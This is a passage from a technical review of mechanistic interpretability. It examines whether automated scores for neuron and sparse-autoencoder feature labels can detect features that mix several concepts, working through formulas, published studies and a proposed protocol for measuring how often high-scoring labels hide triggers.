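and ten labels like it, each covering different activations, would raise it by about 0.05. In a million passages, however, each of these labels adds two correct predictions and 9,999 wrong ones. A list tested only against random negatives can therefore keep improving as it fills up with nearly useless labels.

A stricter test would have four parts:

1. Form the groups and write the labels using one half of the activating examples.
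2. Join the labels with "or" and measure the F1 of the whole list on the other half, together with hard negatives, weighting the results to match the full collection of text.
3. Remove each label in turn, and keep it only if F1 falls by more than a set amount without it.
4. Ask the explainer for a single phrase of the same total length, and keep the list only if it does better.

The third part would remove "Rolla" from NeuronScope's list, because "any town" already covers it. The fourth could replace the labels for IBM and cystic fibrosis with "the letters 'ib'". Bai and colleagues' rule of dropping similar labels would not reliably make either change, because two labels can describe the same trigger in very different words. Comparing a list with a phrase of the same length also keeps the list from scoring higher just because it has more words.

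The required fall in F1 penalizes longer descriptions, and minimum description length could serve the same purpose. Either penalty can remove correct labels for rare triggers. In Foote's example, the second trigger accounts for about 2% of the activations. Removing its label would lower F1 by only about 0.01, so a penalty strong enough to remove most spurious labels would probably remove this one too. With 100 activating test examples, the decision would depend on about two of them. Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting more examples of a suspected rare trigger, but they still have to decide how common a trigger must be for readers to need to know about it.

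### Dividing the neuron instead

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) instead divides neurons in image networks, so that each part can have a short label. It groups a neuron's strongest activations by how much each unit in the previous layer contributed, using HDBSCAN to find the number of groups. Each contribution is the same product of inputs and weights that Foote uses. The neuron is then replaced with one subunit for each group.

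The neuron's original weights are divided among the subunits. For example, a neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans would have three subunits. If a unit in the previous layer contributes mainly when the image shows an ocean, its whole weight goes to the ocean subunit. If another unit contributes equally to all three, each subunit gets a third of that unit's weight. The shares always add up to the original weight, so the sum of the subunits equals the neuron's original value on every input, whereas an SAE's reconstruction does not always match the original.

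Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits are more monosemantic than the original neurons, and about as monosemantic as the units from competing methods, or more so. If the method found too many groups, one concept would still get several labels, but what the network computes would not change. But the groups come only from the strongest activations, so a trigger that activates the neuron weakly may not get its own subunit.

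## Can a score show that a feature mixes concepts?

The usual automated scores measure how well a label predicts a feature's activations. A feature that mixes concepts can get the same score as one that doesn't, although Zhang and Wang describe automated scoring as a way to measure whether features respond to single, coherent concepts.

### One score, two unknowns

Suppose that a label names one of a feature's triggers, and that a second trigger accounts for a share *h* of the activations. With a perfect scorer and a balanced test, the detection score is

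½((1 − *h*) + 1) = 1 − *h*/2

If the hidden share is 20%, the score is 90%. A monosemantic feature with a correct label also scores 90% if the scorer is wrong about one passage in ten, so the score alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

Most real scores probably combine both effects. If the scorer misjudges a share *e* of passages of every kind, the score is

1 − *e* − *h*(1 − 2*e*)/2

This is one equation with two unknowns. A score of 85% fits any of these combinations:

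| Scorer's error rate | Hidden share of activations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 15% | 0% |

In this model, a label with score *S* can have a hidden share of up to 2(1 − *S*). Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74 for real labels, which corresponds to a hidden share of up to 52%. Sampling adds more uncertainty. With 100 active passages and a true hidden share of 30%, the estimate will usually fall between 21% and 39%, even if the scorer is perfect.

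Researchers could solve for *h* if they knew the scorer's error rate, but that rate depends on the label. For example, it seems to be much higher for labels with qualifications.

Reporting accuracy separately for active and inactive passages helps a little. A hidden trigger lowers accuracy only on active passages, so an overall score of 85% would average 70% on active passages and 100% on inactive ones. A scorer that errs equally often on both would get 85% on each. But scorers also tend to miss weak activations, which likewise lowers accuracy on active passages.

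The limit of 2(1 − *S*) applies only if the label excludes the second trigger. "Famous names" covers both triggers of the Socrates and Los Angeles feature. Like other vague labels, it gets a perfect score if no inactive passage in the test fits it. The correct label, "Socrates or Los Angeles", also gets a perfect score. A label can therefore score 100% however much the feature mixes concepts.

### Random features that score well

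A high score can also fail to show that a feature was learned in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features from each SAE and grade the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for the smallest models.

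The researchers also ran the trained model with a new random vector in place of each token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Labels for these features scored close to chance, so the score can be used to detect when there is no pattern to describe.

A random network still carries information about the current token, and an SAE can recover it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the random networks, most features activated on one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, and some features that activated on many different tokens still had high scores.

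These results show that a high score is not evidence that a network learned a feature through training. They don't show that the score fails to detect polysemanticity. A feature that activates only on the word "small" is easy to describe and may well be monosemantic, so it should score high even in a random network.

They also trained an SAE for Pythia-1B with only two features for each number in the layer's activations, compared with the usual 64, and allowed only four to be active at once. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but its interpretability scores were similar. An SAE that small has to omit or merge many concepts, but its scores barely reflected this.

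One of the random-network features resembles the feature for both kinds of cookie. Its top examples all contain the word "trainers", but the word variously means tennis coaches, devices for practising medical procedures, and sports shoes. If the feature activates only on that word, the label "the word 'trainers'" would score equally well whether we count the feature as having one trigger or three.

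Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE instead of the network. In their "soft-frozen" version, each feature's decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In a harsher version, the encoder's directions stayed random, so training could adjust how strong a match had to be to activate a feature, but not what the feature matched. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each SAE using up to 15 top examples, and a second instance of the model judged 50 active and 50 random inactive passages.

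A partly random ("soft-frozen") SAE scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. The small gap is less surprising given that training could still change the soft-frozen SAE's encoder freely, and the encoder determines what activates a feature. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues call the features of their partly random SAEs monosemantic and interpretable, but the scores can't show that the features are monosemantic. One soft-frozen SAE's average score of 0.88 allows an average hidden share of up to 24%, and a score of 0.7 allows up to 60%. The researchers also read the passages behind some features and found coherent themes, such as words for kindness, but they chose the features with the highest scores. A random encoder direction has no particular reason to line up with one concept. Its top examples can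 still share a theme, as the BERT study found for random directions, even when its other activations have little to do with that theme.

The paper presents its results as a criticism of current evaluation methods and not as a verdict against SAEs.

### What purity measures

Of the four FADE measures from Puri and colleagues, purity is the one most closely related to polysemanticity. GPT-4o mini rates how clearly real passages with strong and weak activations express the label: not at all, partly or clearly. The calculation drops the "partly" ratings and ranks the remaining passages by activation. Purity is the average precision of this ranking:

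purity = Σ<sub>j</sub> (*r*<sub>j</sub> − *r*<sub>j−1</sub>) *p*<sub>j</sub>

Here *p*<sub>j</sub> is the share of the top *j* passages that fit the label, and *r*<sub>j</sub> is the share of all fitting passages that are among those *j*. These definitions treat the feature as a detector of whatever the label describes, which reverses the usual roles of precision and recall for labels.

Suppose a feature activates on ten passages. Eight fit the label, and a hidden trigger causes the activations on the other two. If those two activations are the strongest, purity is 0.64. If they are the weakest, purity is 1, because every passage that fits the label still ranks above every passage that doesn't. A detection test with a perfect scorer would give 0.9 in both cases. Purity therefore falls further than the detection score when the hidden trigger is strong, but doesn't fall at all when it is weak.

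Purity also depends on the label. Puri and colleagues allow a feature to represent several unrelated topics as long as the description names them all, so a feature accurately described as "Socrates or Los Angeles" would have perfect purity. A poor label can lower purity without any change in the features. For one Gemma 2 2B SAE, average purity was 0.35 when a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, wrote the labels, and 0.73 when GPT-4o did.

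Mistaken ratings can also make a monosemantic feature look impure. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o to 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to the label, but to only 79% of those that GPT-4o rated as clear examples.

Some evidence suggests that purity falls when features are more mixed. Among four layers of Gemma 2 2B, neurons in layer 12 had the lowest average purity (0.43, compared with 0.54–0.61 for the others). Puri and colleagues also found high polysemanticity when they read 50 features from that layer. But clarity and responsiveness were also lowest there, so the low purity could partly reflect poor labels.

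### Testing examples without a label

If a test doesn't use a label, a low score can't be the result of a bad label. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) proposes a test of this kind, called intruder detection. A person or a language model reads five passages, four that activate a feature and an intruder that activates only other features, and tries to pick out the intruder. Highlighting marks the activating tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. The four passages all come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 20%.

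The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Their accuracy averaged 64% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. The test therefore gives a fairly consistent measure of whether a feature's examples resemble each other.

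It is much weaker as a test for mixtures. Suppose that a feature has two obvious triggers, and that the reader always recognizes which passages belong together. If all four examples come from one trigger, the intruder stands out. If there are two from each, the intruder is still the only passage without a partner. The reader has to guess only when the split is three to one, which leaves two odd passages. The expected accuracy is

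1 − 2*h*(1 − *h*)(*h*² + (1 − *h*)²)

Accuracy is 91% when the second trigger causes 5% of the activations, 78% when it causes 20%, and 75% when it causes half. It never falls below 75%, which is higher than the researchers' average for real features. In practice, a two-and-two split might confuse readers and lower accuracy, but a fairly high score doesn't rule out two triggers.

A feature can score even higher if its triggers produce activations of different strengths, because each set of four examples then comes from only one trigger and a perfect reader scores 100%.

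Paulo and Belrose ran a second version in which all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of its activation range. If a feature were monosemantic and either on or off, the passages would look alike and accuracy at picking the odd one out would be about 20%. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 51% over 3,700 features. With four weak passages and one strong one, it scored about 13%, worse than guessing.

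Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both binary and monosemantic, which leaves open which property the features lack. The strength of a monosemantic feature for anger could reflect how angry a passage is, and a reader could tell mild annoyance from rage. Paulo and Belrose expected such features to give similar results in both directions, but they didn't find this. A third possibility is that weak activations are noisier and less related to the concept.

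They also propose a cheaper test that compares vectors. It checks whether a new activating passage *q* is closer to other activating passages than to inactive ones:

Δ = (average similarity of *q* to activating passages) − (average similarity of *q* to inactive passages)

The comparison also uses a corresponding difference for inactive passages, and the score is an AUROC. Fine-tuning the embedding model for this task raised the scores' correlation with the human intruder scores from 0.42 to 0.78.

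Averaging makes this test insensitive to mixtures. Suppose two passages have a similarity of 0.8 if they share a trigger and 0.2 otherwise. For a feature with one trigger, Δ is 0.6. For an even mixture of two triggers, Δ is 0.3, still well above the value of about zero for an inactive passage. An AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so the mixed feature could get a perfect score.

### An index for vision neurons

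Gupta and Kumar try to measure polysemanticity directly. They take the 50 image patches that most strongly activate a neuron in ResNet-50, turn them into vectors with the image-and-text model CLIP, and sort them into two to five groups. Their index multiplies three numbers:

index = *Ŝ* × *Q̂* × *D̂*

*S* is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are, and *Q* measures how closely they match the image categories. For *D*, the method compares each group with 1,602 phrases and takes the gap in similarity between the best match and the runner-up. The hats mean that each raw score *x* has been compared with scores from randomized data, whose mean is μ and standard deviation σ:

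*x̂* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*x* − μ)/σ</sup>)

A score at the level of chance becomes 0.5, so a neuron at that level on all three has an index of 0.125.

The index separated real neurons from randomized data with an AUROC of 0.987 in ResNet-50's last block of layers and 0.940 in the block before it. This shows that the real patches have some structure, but the patches for a neuron that responds only to dogs would have structure too. To validate the index as a measure of polysemanticity, researchers would have to test it on neurons already known to respond to one concept or to several.

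The formula for *D* also doesn't require the groups to have different names, so two groups of dog pictures could raise the index if both clearly matched "dog". The index does behave as intended in an example from Gupta and Kumar, where a neuron whose patches split between column-like structures and foliage scored higher than one for dog faces.

*S* alone perfectly separated the last block from randomized data (AUROC 1.000), which is puzzling because the rotation the paper describes can't change a silhouette score.

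Gupta and Kumar then edited images to test whether the groups affect the neurons. For ten neurons with a high index, they replaced the patch that activated the neuron most strongly. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, while a patch from another of the neuron's groups lowered it. They take this as evidence that the groups are real. However, a neuron with two independent triggers should respond to either one. The activation may have dropped because the patch from the other group fit the surrounding image less well, or because the groups are not independent triggers.

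The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produced a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.42, and *D* scores from two different text models correlated at 0.21. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that the index, like any method that starts from the top examples, misses triggers that activate a neuron only moderately.

### When the explainer and the scorer make the same mistake

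Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. each used one language model both to write labels and to grade them. Oikarinen and Weng argue that different models should do the two jobs. An explainer's label might describe a concept wrongly, or in a code that people can't interpret, and still score well if the scorer interprets it the same way. For example, an explainer could write "famous names" for a feature that responds only to ancient philosophers. If the scorer also interpreted "famous names" as ancient philosophers, its predictions would be right, but the label would mislead people.

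*DECODE* acknowledges that a model may favour its own labels, but argues that the risk is smaller when the scorer classifies passages instead of judging a label's quality. That argument is reasonable for a preference about style, but classifying passages doesn't help when the labeller and scorer share a misreading, because the classifications would rest on it too.

Tests with several models have found little favouritism. GPT-4o mini graded labels from six explainers for Puri and colleagues, including its own:

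| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The scoring model's own labels tied with those of Llama 3.3 70B on two measures and scored slightly higher on clarity. GPT-4o's labels did best, but GPT-4o comes from the same company as the scoring model and may have similar tendencies. Swapping the explainer and the scorer also made little difference in Delisle and Tan's experiment.

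Models from different companies may still share tendencies that people don't have. In the intruder test, the four stronger language models' scores mostly correlated at 0.85–0.90 with each other, but only at 0.76–0.83 with the human scores. Some of that difference is noise, because people answered 10–20 questions per feature while the models answered 100.

Using several models doesn't help if they all rely on the same outside knowledge. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) studied a related task, in which language models use explanations of a text classifier to predict its answers. Across three kinds of explanation and three language models, explanations of very different quality got similar scores. The paper hypothesizes that the models would have made mostly the same predictions without the explanations. A survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025),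 raises the same concern about simulation scores for features.

A control without the label can measure how much of a score comes from what the scorer would predict anyway. Chen trained a small text model to predict activations from a label and a passage, and trained a second copy with the label left blank. Any difference between the two copies' scores comes from the labels. The same control would work for a large scorer, which could grade each passage with and without the label.

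Rewording labels is a weaker check if the same model rewords and scores them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* used Gemini Flash for both tasks and warns that this may have made the scores look more stable than they are.

The passages given to the explainer and the scorer can also underrepresent the same trigger. Suppose a second trigger causes 20% of all activations but only 2% of the strongest. If both the explainer's examples and the test passages come from the strongest activations, the explainer will probably miss the trigger, and a label that omits it will score about 99%, even with a different scorer.

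### Checking scores against known mixtures

A score can be repeatable and still fail to detect mixing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard interpretability score five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with different random choices each time. The average was 0.839 and the standard deviation was 0.004, so a difference of 0.016 between two single runs is large enough to be reliable. But by the formula above, that average allows an average hidden share of up to 32%.

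Chanin tested several other SAE measures on artificial activations, for which the true features are known. Chanin could not include the interpretability score because it needs real text, which the artificial features don't have.

Researchers could get around this by taking two unrelated real features with well-tested labels, pooling their activating passages in a chosen proportion, and treating the result as one feature. If the main feature's label scored 90% before the pooling, and the second feature supplied 20% of the pooled passages, the formula predicts a score of 82%. Researchers would already have measured the scorer's errors with that label on the original feature, so they could attribute the change in score to the mixing. They could also use the pooled features to measure how much purity and the intruder test respond to a second trigger at each proportion and activation strength.

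## How often do high-scoring labels hide several concepts?

Anyone who keeps only the labels above some score will want to know how many of them still hide a second concept. For a threshold *t*, the answer is a share:

rate(*t*) = (features scoring at least *t* that have two or more unrelated triggers) / (all features scoring at least *t*)

No published study seems to have measured it. Researchers who score labels rarely count triggers, and those who count triggers rarely score labels.

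The rate depends on how common polysemantic features are and on how well the score filters them out. Suppose 40% of an SAE's features are polysemantic, and half of these pass the threshold, compared with 70% of the monosemantic ones. Of every 100 features, 20 polysemantic and 42 monosemantic ones pass, so the rate is 20/62, or 32%. The rate also depends on how rare a trigger can be and still count. A label with a detection score of 0.9 can leave out triggers that cause up to 20% of the activations, so it will mostly hide minor triggers, unless it is vague enough to cover everything.

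### Figures that count something else

Several percentages from earlier work look like this rate but aren't:

| Figure | What it counts | Why it isn't the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 31% and 85% | Image-network neurons judged polysemantic by a loose and a strict test | No label scores, and the two tests disagree widely |
| 38% | Delphi labels that failed Parkhamchuk and Payne's requirements | Most failed for reasons other than hidden concepts |
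| 77.5% | SAE features whose top examples Meng and colleagues found incoherent | Includes features with no pattern at all |
| 82.1% | SAE features that share a label with another feature, from McCann | Counts features per label, not concepts per feature |

The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested neuron labels with high simulation scores. The labels had low F1, and most of the missed activations they inspected formed coherent concepts unrelated to the label. Many of the best-scoring neuron labels of 2023 therefore probably left out other concepts that activated the neuron, but Huang and colleagues didn't count how many did.

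In one case, PRISM gave a GPT-2 XL neuron five labels that readers rated as only moderately similar. In another, *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) examines a feature of the small model SmolLM2-135M that had perfect detection and fuzzing scores, and concludes that such scores can overestimate how interpretable a feature is. The researchers didn't pick the feature to make this point, but we can't estimate from one feature how often this happens.

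### Dominant features

Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 of their features. They wanted to know whether the features that contribute most to an SAE's output are as easy to explain as the rest. They define the dominance of feature *i* at a token *x* as its share of the total activation,

ρ<sub>i</sub>(*x*) = |*f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)| / Σ<sub>j</sub> |*f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*)|

and average it over all tokens. Dominance is very uneven. The SAEs have thousands of features each, yet in the median SAE the ten most frequently active ones supplied 7.8% of the activation at a token.

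For each SAE, Zhang and Wang sorted the features by dominance, divided them into quarters, and sampled 20 from each quarter. They left out features that activated in fewer than 80 of the collected passages. Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote a label for each feature from the 20 passages with the strongest activations. It then used the label to rank three other passages, one each with high, medium and low activation. A feature's score was the share of 20 such rankings that were entirely correct. Guessing would score about 17%.

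The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, and the others averaged 64.1%. With so many SAEs, this gap of 2.3 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and about a third of the SAEs didn't show it. The gap also varied by SAE design. Dominant features scored 5.9 points lower than the others in BatchTopK SAEs, but 1.7 points higher in Gated SAEs.

The choice of language models made an even larger difference. On six SAEs, the gap was 11 points when Mistral 7B both wrote and graded the labels, 3 points when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them and Mistral graded them, and 19 points when GPT-5.6 Sol did both. The direction of the gap was more stable than its size, and a gap of about 2 points remained when Zhang and Wang compared dominant features with others that activate about equally often. Among larger models, dominant features scored lower in 75% of the SAEs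 for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42–50% of those for three Qwen3 models, about what would be expected if dominance made no difference.

Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as less monosemantic, although they acknowledge that the ranking test doesn't determine how many concepts a feature has. Two made-up features show why it can't. The first is monosemantic and simply on or off, and has a correct label. The scorer can recognize the inactive passage but has to guess the order of the two active ones, so the score averages 50%. The second has a hidden trigger behind 20% of its activations, but its label lets the scorer predict the strength of the other 80% perfectly. If the scorer puts passages that don't fit the label last and guesses their order, the expected score is

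(1 − *h*)² + *h*(1 − *h*)/2 + *h*²/6

where *h* is the hidden share. For *h* = 0.2 this is 73%, so the polysemantic feature beats the monosemantic one.

Another experiment by Zhang and Wang suggests that the gap has more to do with the strength of activations than with hidden triggers. In two SAEs with gaps of 12 and 10 points on the ranking test, the gap disappeared when they gave the same features a yes-or-no test. If the labels were missing a common trigger, the yes-or-no scores should have been lower too. Labels for dominant features may be as good as other labels at predicting whether a feature activates, but worse at predicting how strongly. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it covered only two SAEs, both chosen for their large gaps.

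### SAEs with known concepts

Artificial data avoids the problem of judging labels. Zhang and Wang generated activations from 128 known concepts and trained 105 SAEs on them. For each feature, they found the single concept that correlated best with its activations, and also the best pair joined by AND and the best pair joined by OR. They chose these on one half of the data and measured the correlations on the other half, so lucky matches wouldn't count:

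| Features | Best single concept | Best AND | Best OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most dominant quarter | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| All others | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Dominant features and the other features both matched an OR of two concepts better than any single concept, as polysemantic features would. Adding the second concept improved the match more for dominant features, even though they also matched a single concept better than the other features did.

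A second measure asks whether a feature activates only when one particular concept is present. If the concept is present in a share *p* of all examples and a share *r* of those that activate the feature, the score is

(*r* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

The measure is 1 if the feature never activates without the concept, and 0 if the two are unrelated. In 210 SAEs of six sizes, dominant features averaged 0.08–0.09 and the others 0.10–0.11. Both averages are far from 1, though Zhang and Wang emphasize the difference between the groups. When a feature was active, even its best-matching concept was, on average, at most about 11 percentage points more common than usual.

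On this evidence, mixing was normal in these SAEs. However, the measure counts even the faintest activations, which may be mostly noise. The artificial features also had no text or labels, so there is no way to tell which would have received high scores.

### One concept split by context

An SAE can also do the opposite and divide one concept among several features, each active in a different context. Zhang and Wang call this "feature sharding". For example, an SAE might have one feature for colour in passages about women and another for colour at the start of a sentence. The features add nearly the same direction to the SAE's output, but their encoders respond to different inputs.

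In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature activates on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions have a similarity of only 0.21. In 192 test passages, the first activated 316 times and the second 57 times, but they activated together only seven times. Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was active, such as "The campaign's central". Adding either direction made "aim" more likely to be the next word in most of the prompts, and did so more than adding directions from unrelated features. The two features therefore had similar effects, although different words activated them.

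It is unclear how often high-scoring labels hide several concepts. Among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, 21.5% activated in largely separate places. But so did 80% of pairs with dissimilar directions, so separate activation alone proves little. GPT-5.6 Sol twice read examples from the pairs that had similar directions but activated separately. In 16% of these pairs, it found two versions of a common concept both times, such as "they" and "he or she". In about half, it found too little evidence to judge at least once.

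A split feature is compositional because it responds only when both the concept and the context are present. The label "colour" would be too broad for it but would not hide a second concept. A study of how often high-scoring labels hide several concepts should therefore count labels that omit a condition separately from labels that omit a trigger, because either omission can lower the score.

### Features labelled "reasoning"

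A label can also name the wrong concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that researchers might take to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing their activations on worked reasoning with those on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues measured the difference with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the values. They usually selected the 100 features with the largest *d* for each combination of model, layer and collection of reasoning text.

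They then inserted a few words or short phrases that strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. In most cases, three words went into a passage of about 64 tokens. If the feature really detected reasoning, this should have made little difference. The table shows the size of the largest effect for each feature, using reasoning from difficult mathematics problems:

| Model and layer | Large effect (*d* ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
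|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

In the main experiments, 45–90% of the features responded at least slightly. The paper gives this range for all 22 configurations, but its appendices report 43% in two of them and 95–96% in two others. The share of features with a large effect is a better guide to how many were mainly word detectors. That share was 23–66% in the main experiments and much lower in the Gemma 2 models.

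For features that didn't respond to inserted words, Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected, then possible counterexamples to the "reasoning" label. Some were texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and others were reworded reasoning that shouldn't. The label failed for all 248 features tested this way in the main experiments. Many of them responded to openings such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given".

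That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. A search that long might find counterexamples for almost any feature, including one with a good label. Running the same search on features with simple, well-tested labels would show how often it rejects a correct label.

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for SAEs to pick up cue words. They model an activation during reasoning as a fixed cue of size *a* plus variation of size *b*, which is spread over many directions because the same reasoning can take many forms. The penalty λ on the SAE's activations removes any component smaller than λ/2. If *n* is the number of directions, the average share of the variation's squared size that survives is at most

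2φ(*u*)/*u*, where *u* = λ√*n* / 2*b*

and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *u*. With *b* = 1, λ = 0.5 and 100 directions, at most 1.4% survives, while a cue larger than 0.25 still gets through.

These features had no automated labels or scores, so the results don't directly measure the rate. Labeling a feature for "Let's break down" as "reasoning" hides one simpler concept, so the feature isn't necessarily polysemantic. Ma and colleagues don't rule out that some features mix cue words with aspects of reasoning, which would make them polysemantic. The results from inserting words do show how a label can pass an ordinary test. If cue words are common in reasoning and rare elsewhere, "reasoning" will predict the activations well until someone tests the two separately.

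### What human raters were asked

In *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), five raters judged whether each of 405 features from 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B was mostly monosemantic, answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". They saw examples from the whole range of activations and didn't know which SAE a feature came from. The three SAE designs in the study received similar ratings. The paper shows the share of each answer in a bar graph, but its text gives no overall percentage.

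Because of the word "mostly", raters could fairly answer "Yes" for a feature with one main trigger and a minor one, and minor triggers are the ones a high-scoring label is most likely to hide. The raters also judged each feature only once, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree.

The same study collected almost all the data needed to calculate this rate. Gemini Flash wrote labels for 1,000 features from each SAE and predicted their activations, but the paper reports the prediction scores separately from the human ratings. Comparing the two for the same features would have shown how many high-scoring ones got a "No" from the human raters. The scores would still have been inflated, since Gemini made its predictions for the same passages it had used to write the labels.

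An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), collected ratings for 342 features of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma 7B. Raters judged whether each feature had an explanation, particularly for its strongest examples. A polysemantic feature could easily get a "Yes" if one trigger supplied all of those examples, so the "Yes" answers can't be used to count monosemantic features.

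### Do SAEs mix concepts less than the models they describe?

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares SAE features with the neurons of Gemma 2 2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. It uses five text datasets in which every word or passage already had a category, such as a part of speech or a news topic. For each category, it lists the 80 features with the highest average activation. It divides the number of features that appear in every category's list by the number that appear in at least one.

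For four parts of speech, this overlap was about 38% for neurons and 18% for an SAE with about 16,000 features. An SAE with about 65,000 features had less overlap in all five collections. An overlap of 18% means that between about 18 and 37 of the 80 features in each list appear in all four lists, depending on how the remaining features overlap. The 18% is therefore not the share of each list that all four have in common, and it isn't the share of features that are polysemantic.

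A feature on all four lists may also be monosemantic. A feature for sports, for example, would activate on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The hypothetical feature for Socrates and Los Angeles responds to two concepts but would appear only on the list for nouns. The overlap measures how closely features follow the chosen categories, which is only loosely related to how many concepts they respond to.

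Fereidouni and colleagues also compared the full range of activations for each category. If *f*<sub>c</sub> is the distribution of a feature's activations in category *c*, and there are *k* categories, their separability score is

*D* = √((*H*(average of the *f*<sub>c</sub>) − average of *H*(*f*<sub>c</sub>)) / log₂ *k*)

where *H* is the entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out a distribution is. *D* is 0 when the activations look the same in every category and 1 when they never overlap. The averages for Gemma 2 2B were:

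| | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia topics | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

SAE features separated the categories better in every case, and this made one way of removing a concept from the model's activations more precise. Reducing each activation according to how likely it is to come from that concept was more precise with SAE features in 38 of 40 comparisons, but switching whole features off was more precise with them in only 19 of 40.

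High separability doesn't rule out polysemanticity. A feature that activates strongly on business news and weakly on sport could score close to 1, and Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a feature may still count as monosemantic. But it still responds to both topics, and the label "business news" would leave out sport. Rare features are also more likely to score high, because the score is set to 1 whenever all of a feature's activations come from one category.

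Evidence from ambiguous words is less consistent about whether larger SAEs help. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tested whether features respond differently to different meanings of the same word, and found that larger SAEs generally did better. But *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found almost no change in GPT-2 when the SAE had four times as many features. The first paper also found that SAEs designed for more accurate and sparser reconstructions didn't necessarily separate meanings better, which fits Mencattini and colleagues' prediction that an SAE can perform well and still mix concepts.

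### How to measure the rate

Measuring this directly would take a few hundred hours of reading. Researchers would choose one SAE, one score and one threshold, such as a detection score of 0.9 with random negatives. They would then draw 400 features at random from those that pass the threshold. They would also include 100 features that score below it, to see whether high-scoring features are less likely to mix concepts.

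For each feature, the readers need examples from the whole range of activations. If the researchers draw 150 activating passages at random, a trigger that accounts for 5% of the activations will appear at least three times in 98% of such samples, but one that accounts for 1% will do so in only 19%. The reported rate should therefore cover only triggers that account for at least 5% of the activations.

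Three people would sort each feature's passages into groups without seeing the label or the score. At five seconds a passage, the sorting would take about 310 hours in total. Since people often find patterns in random sentences, the researchers should look for new passages that fit each group, and count the group as a trigger only if the new passages activate the feature much more often than random text does.

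The researchers also have to choose the level of detail before sorting. One workable rule is to count two groups, such as dogs and cats, as a single concept if some phrase covers both and the feature activates on most other passages that fit the phrase. Repeating the count with a stricter and a looser version of the rule would show how much the answer depends on the choice of rule.

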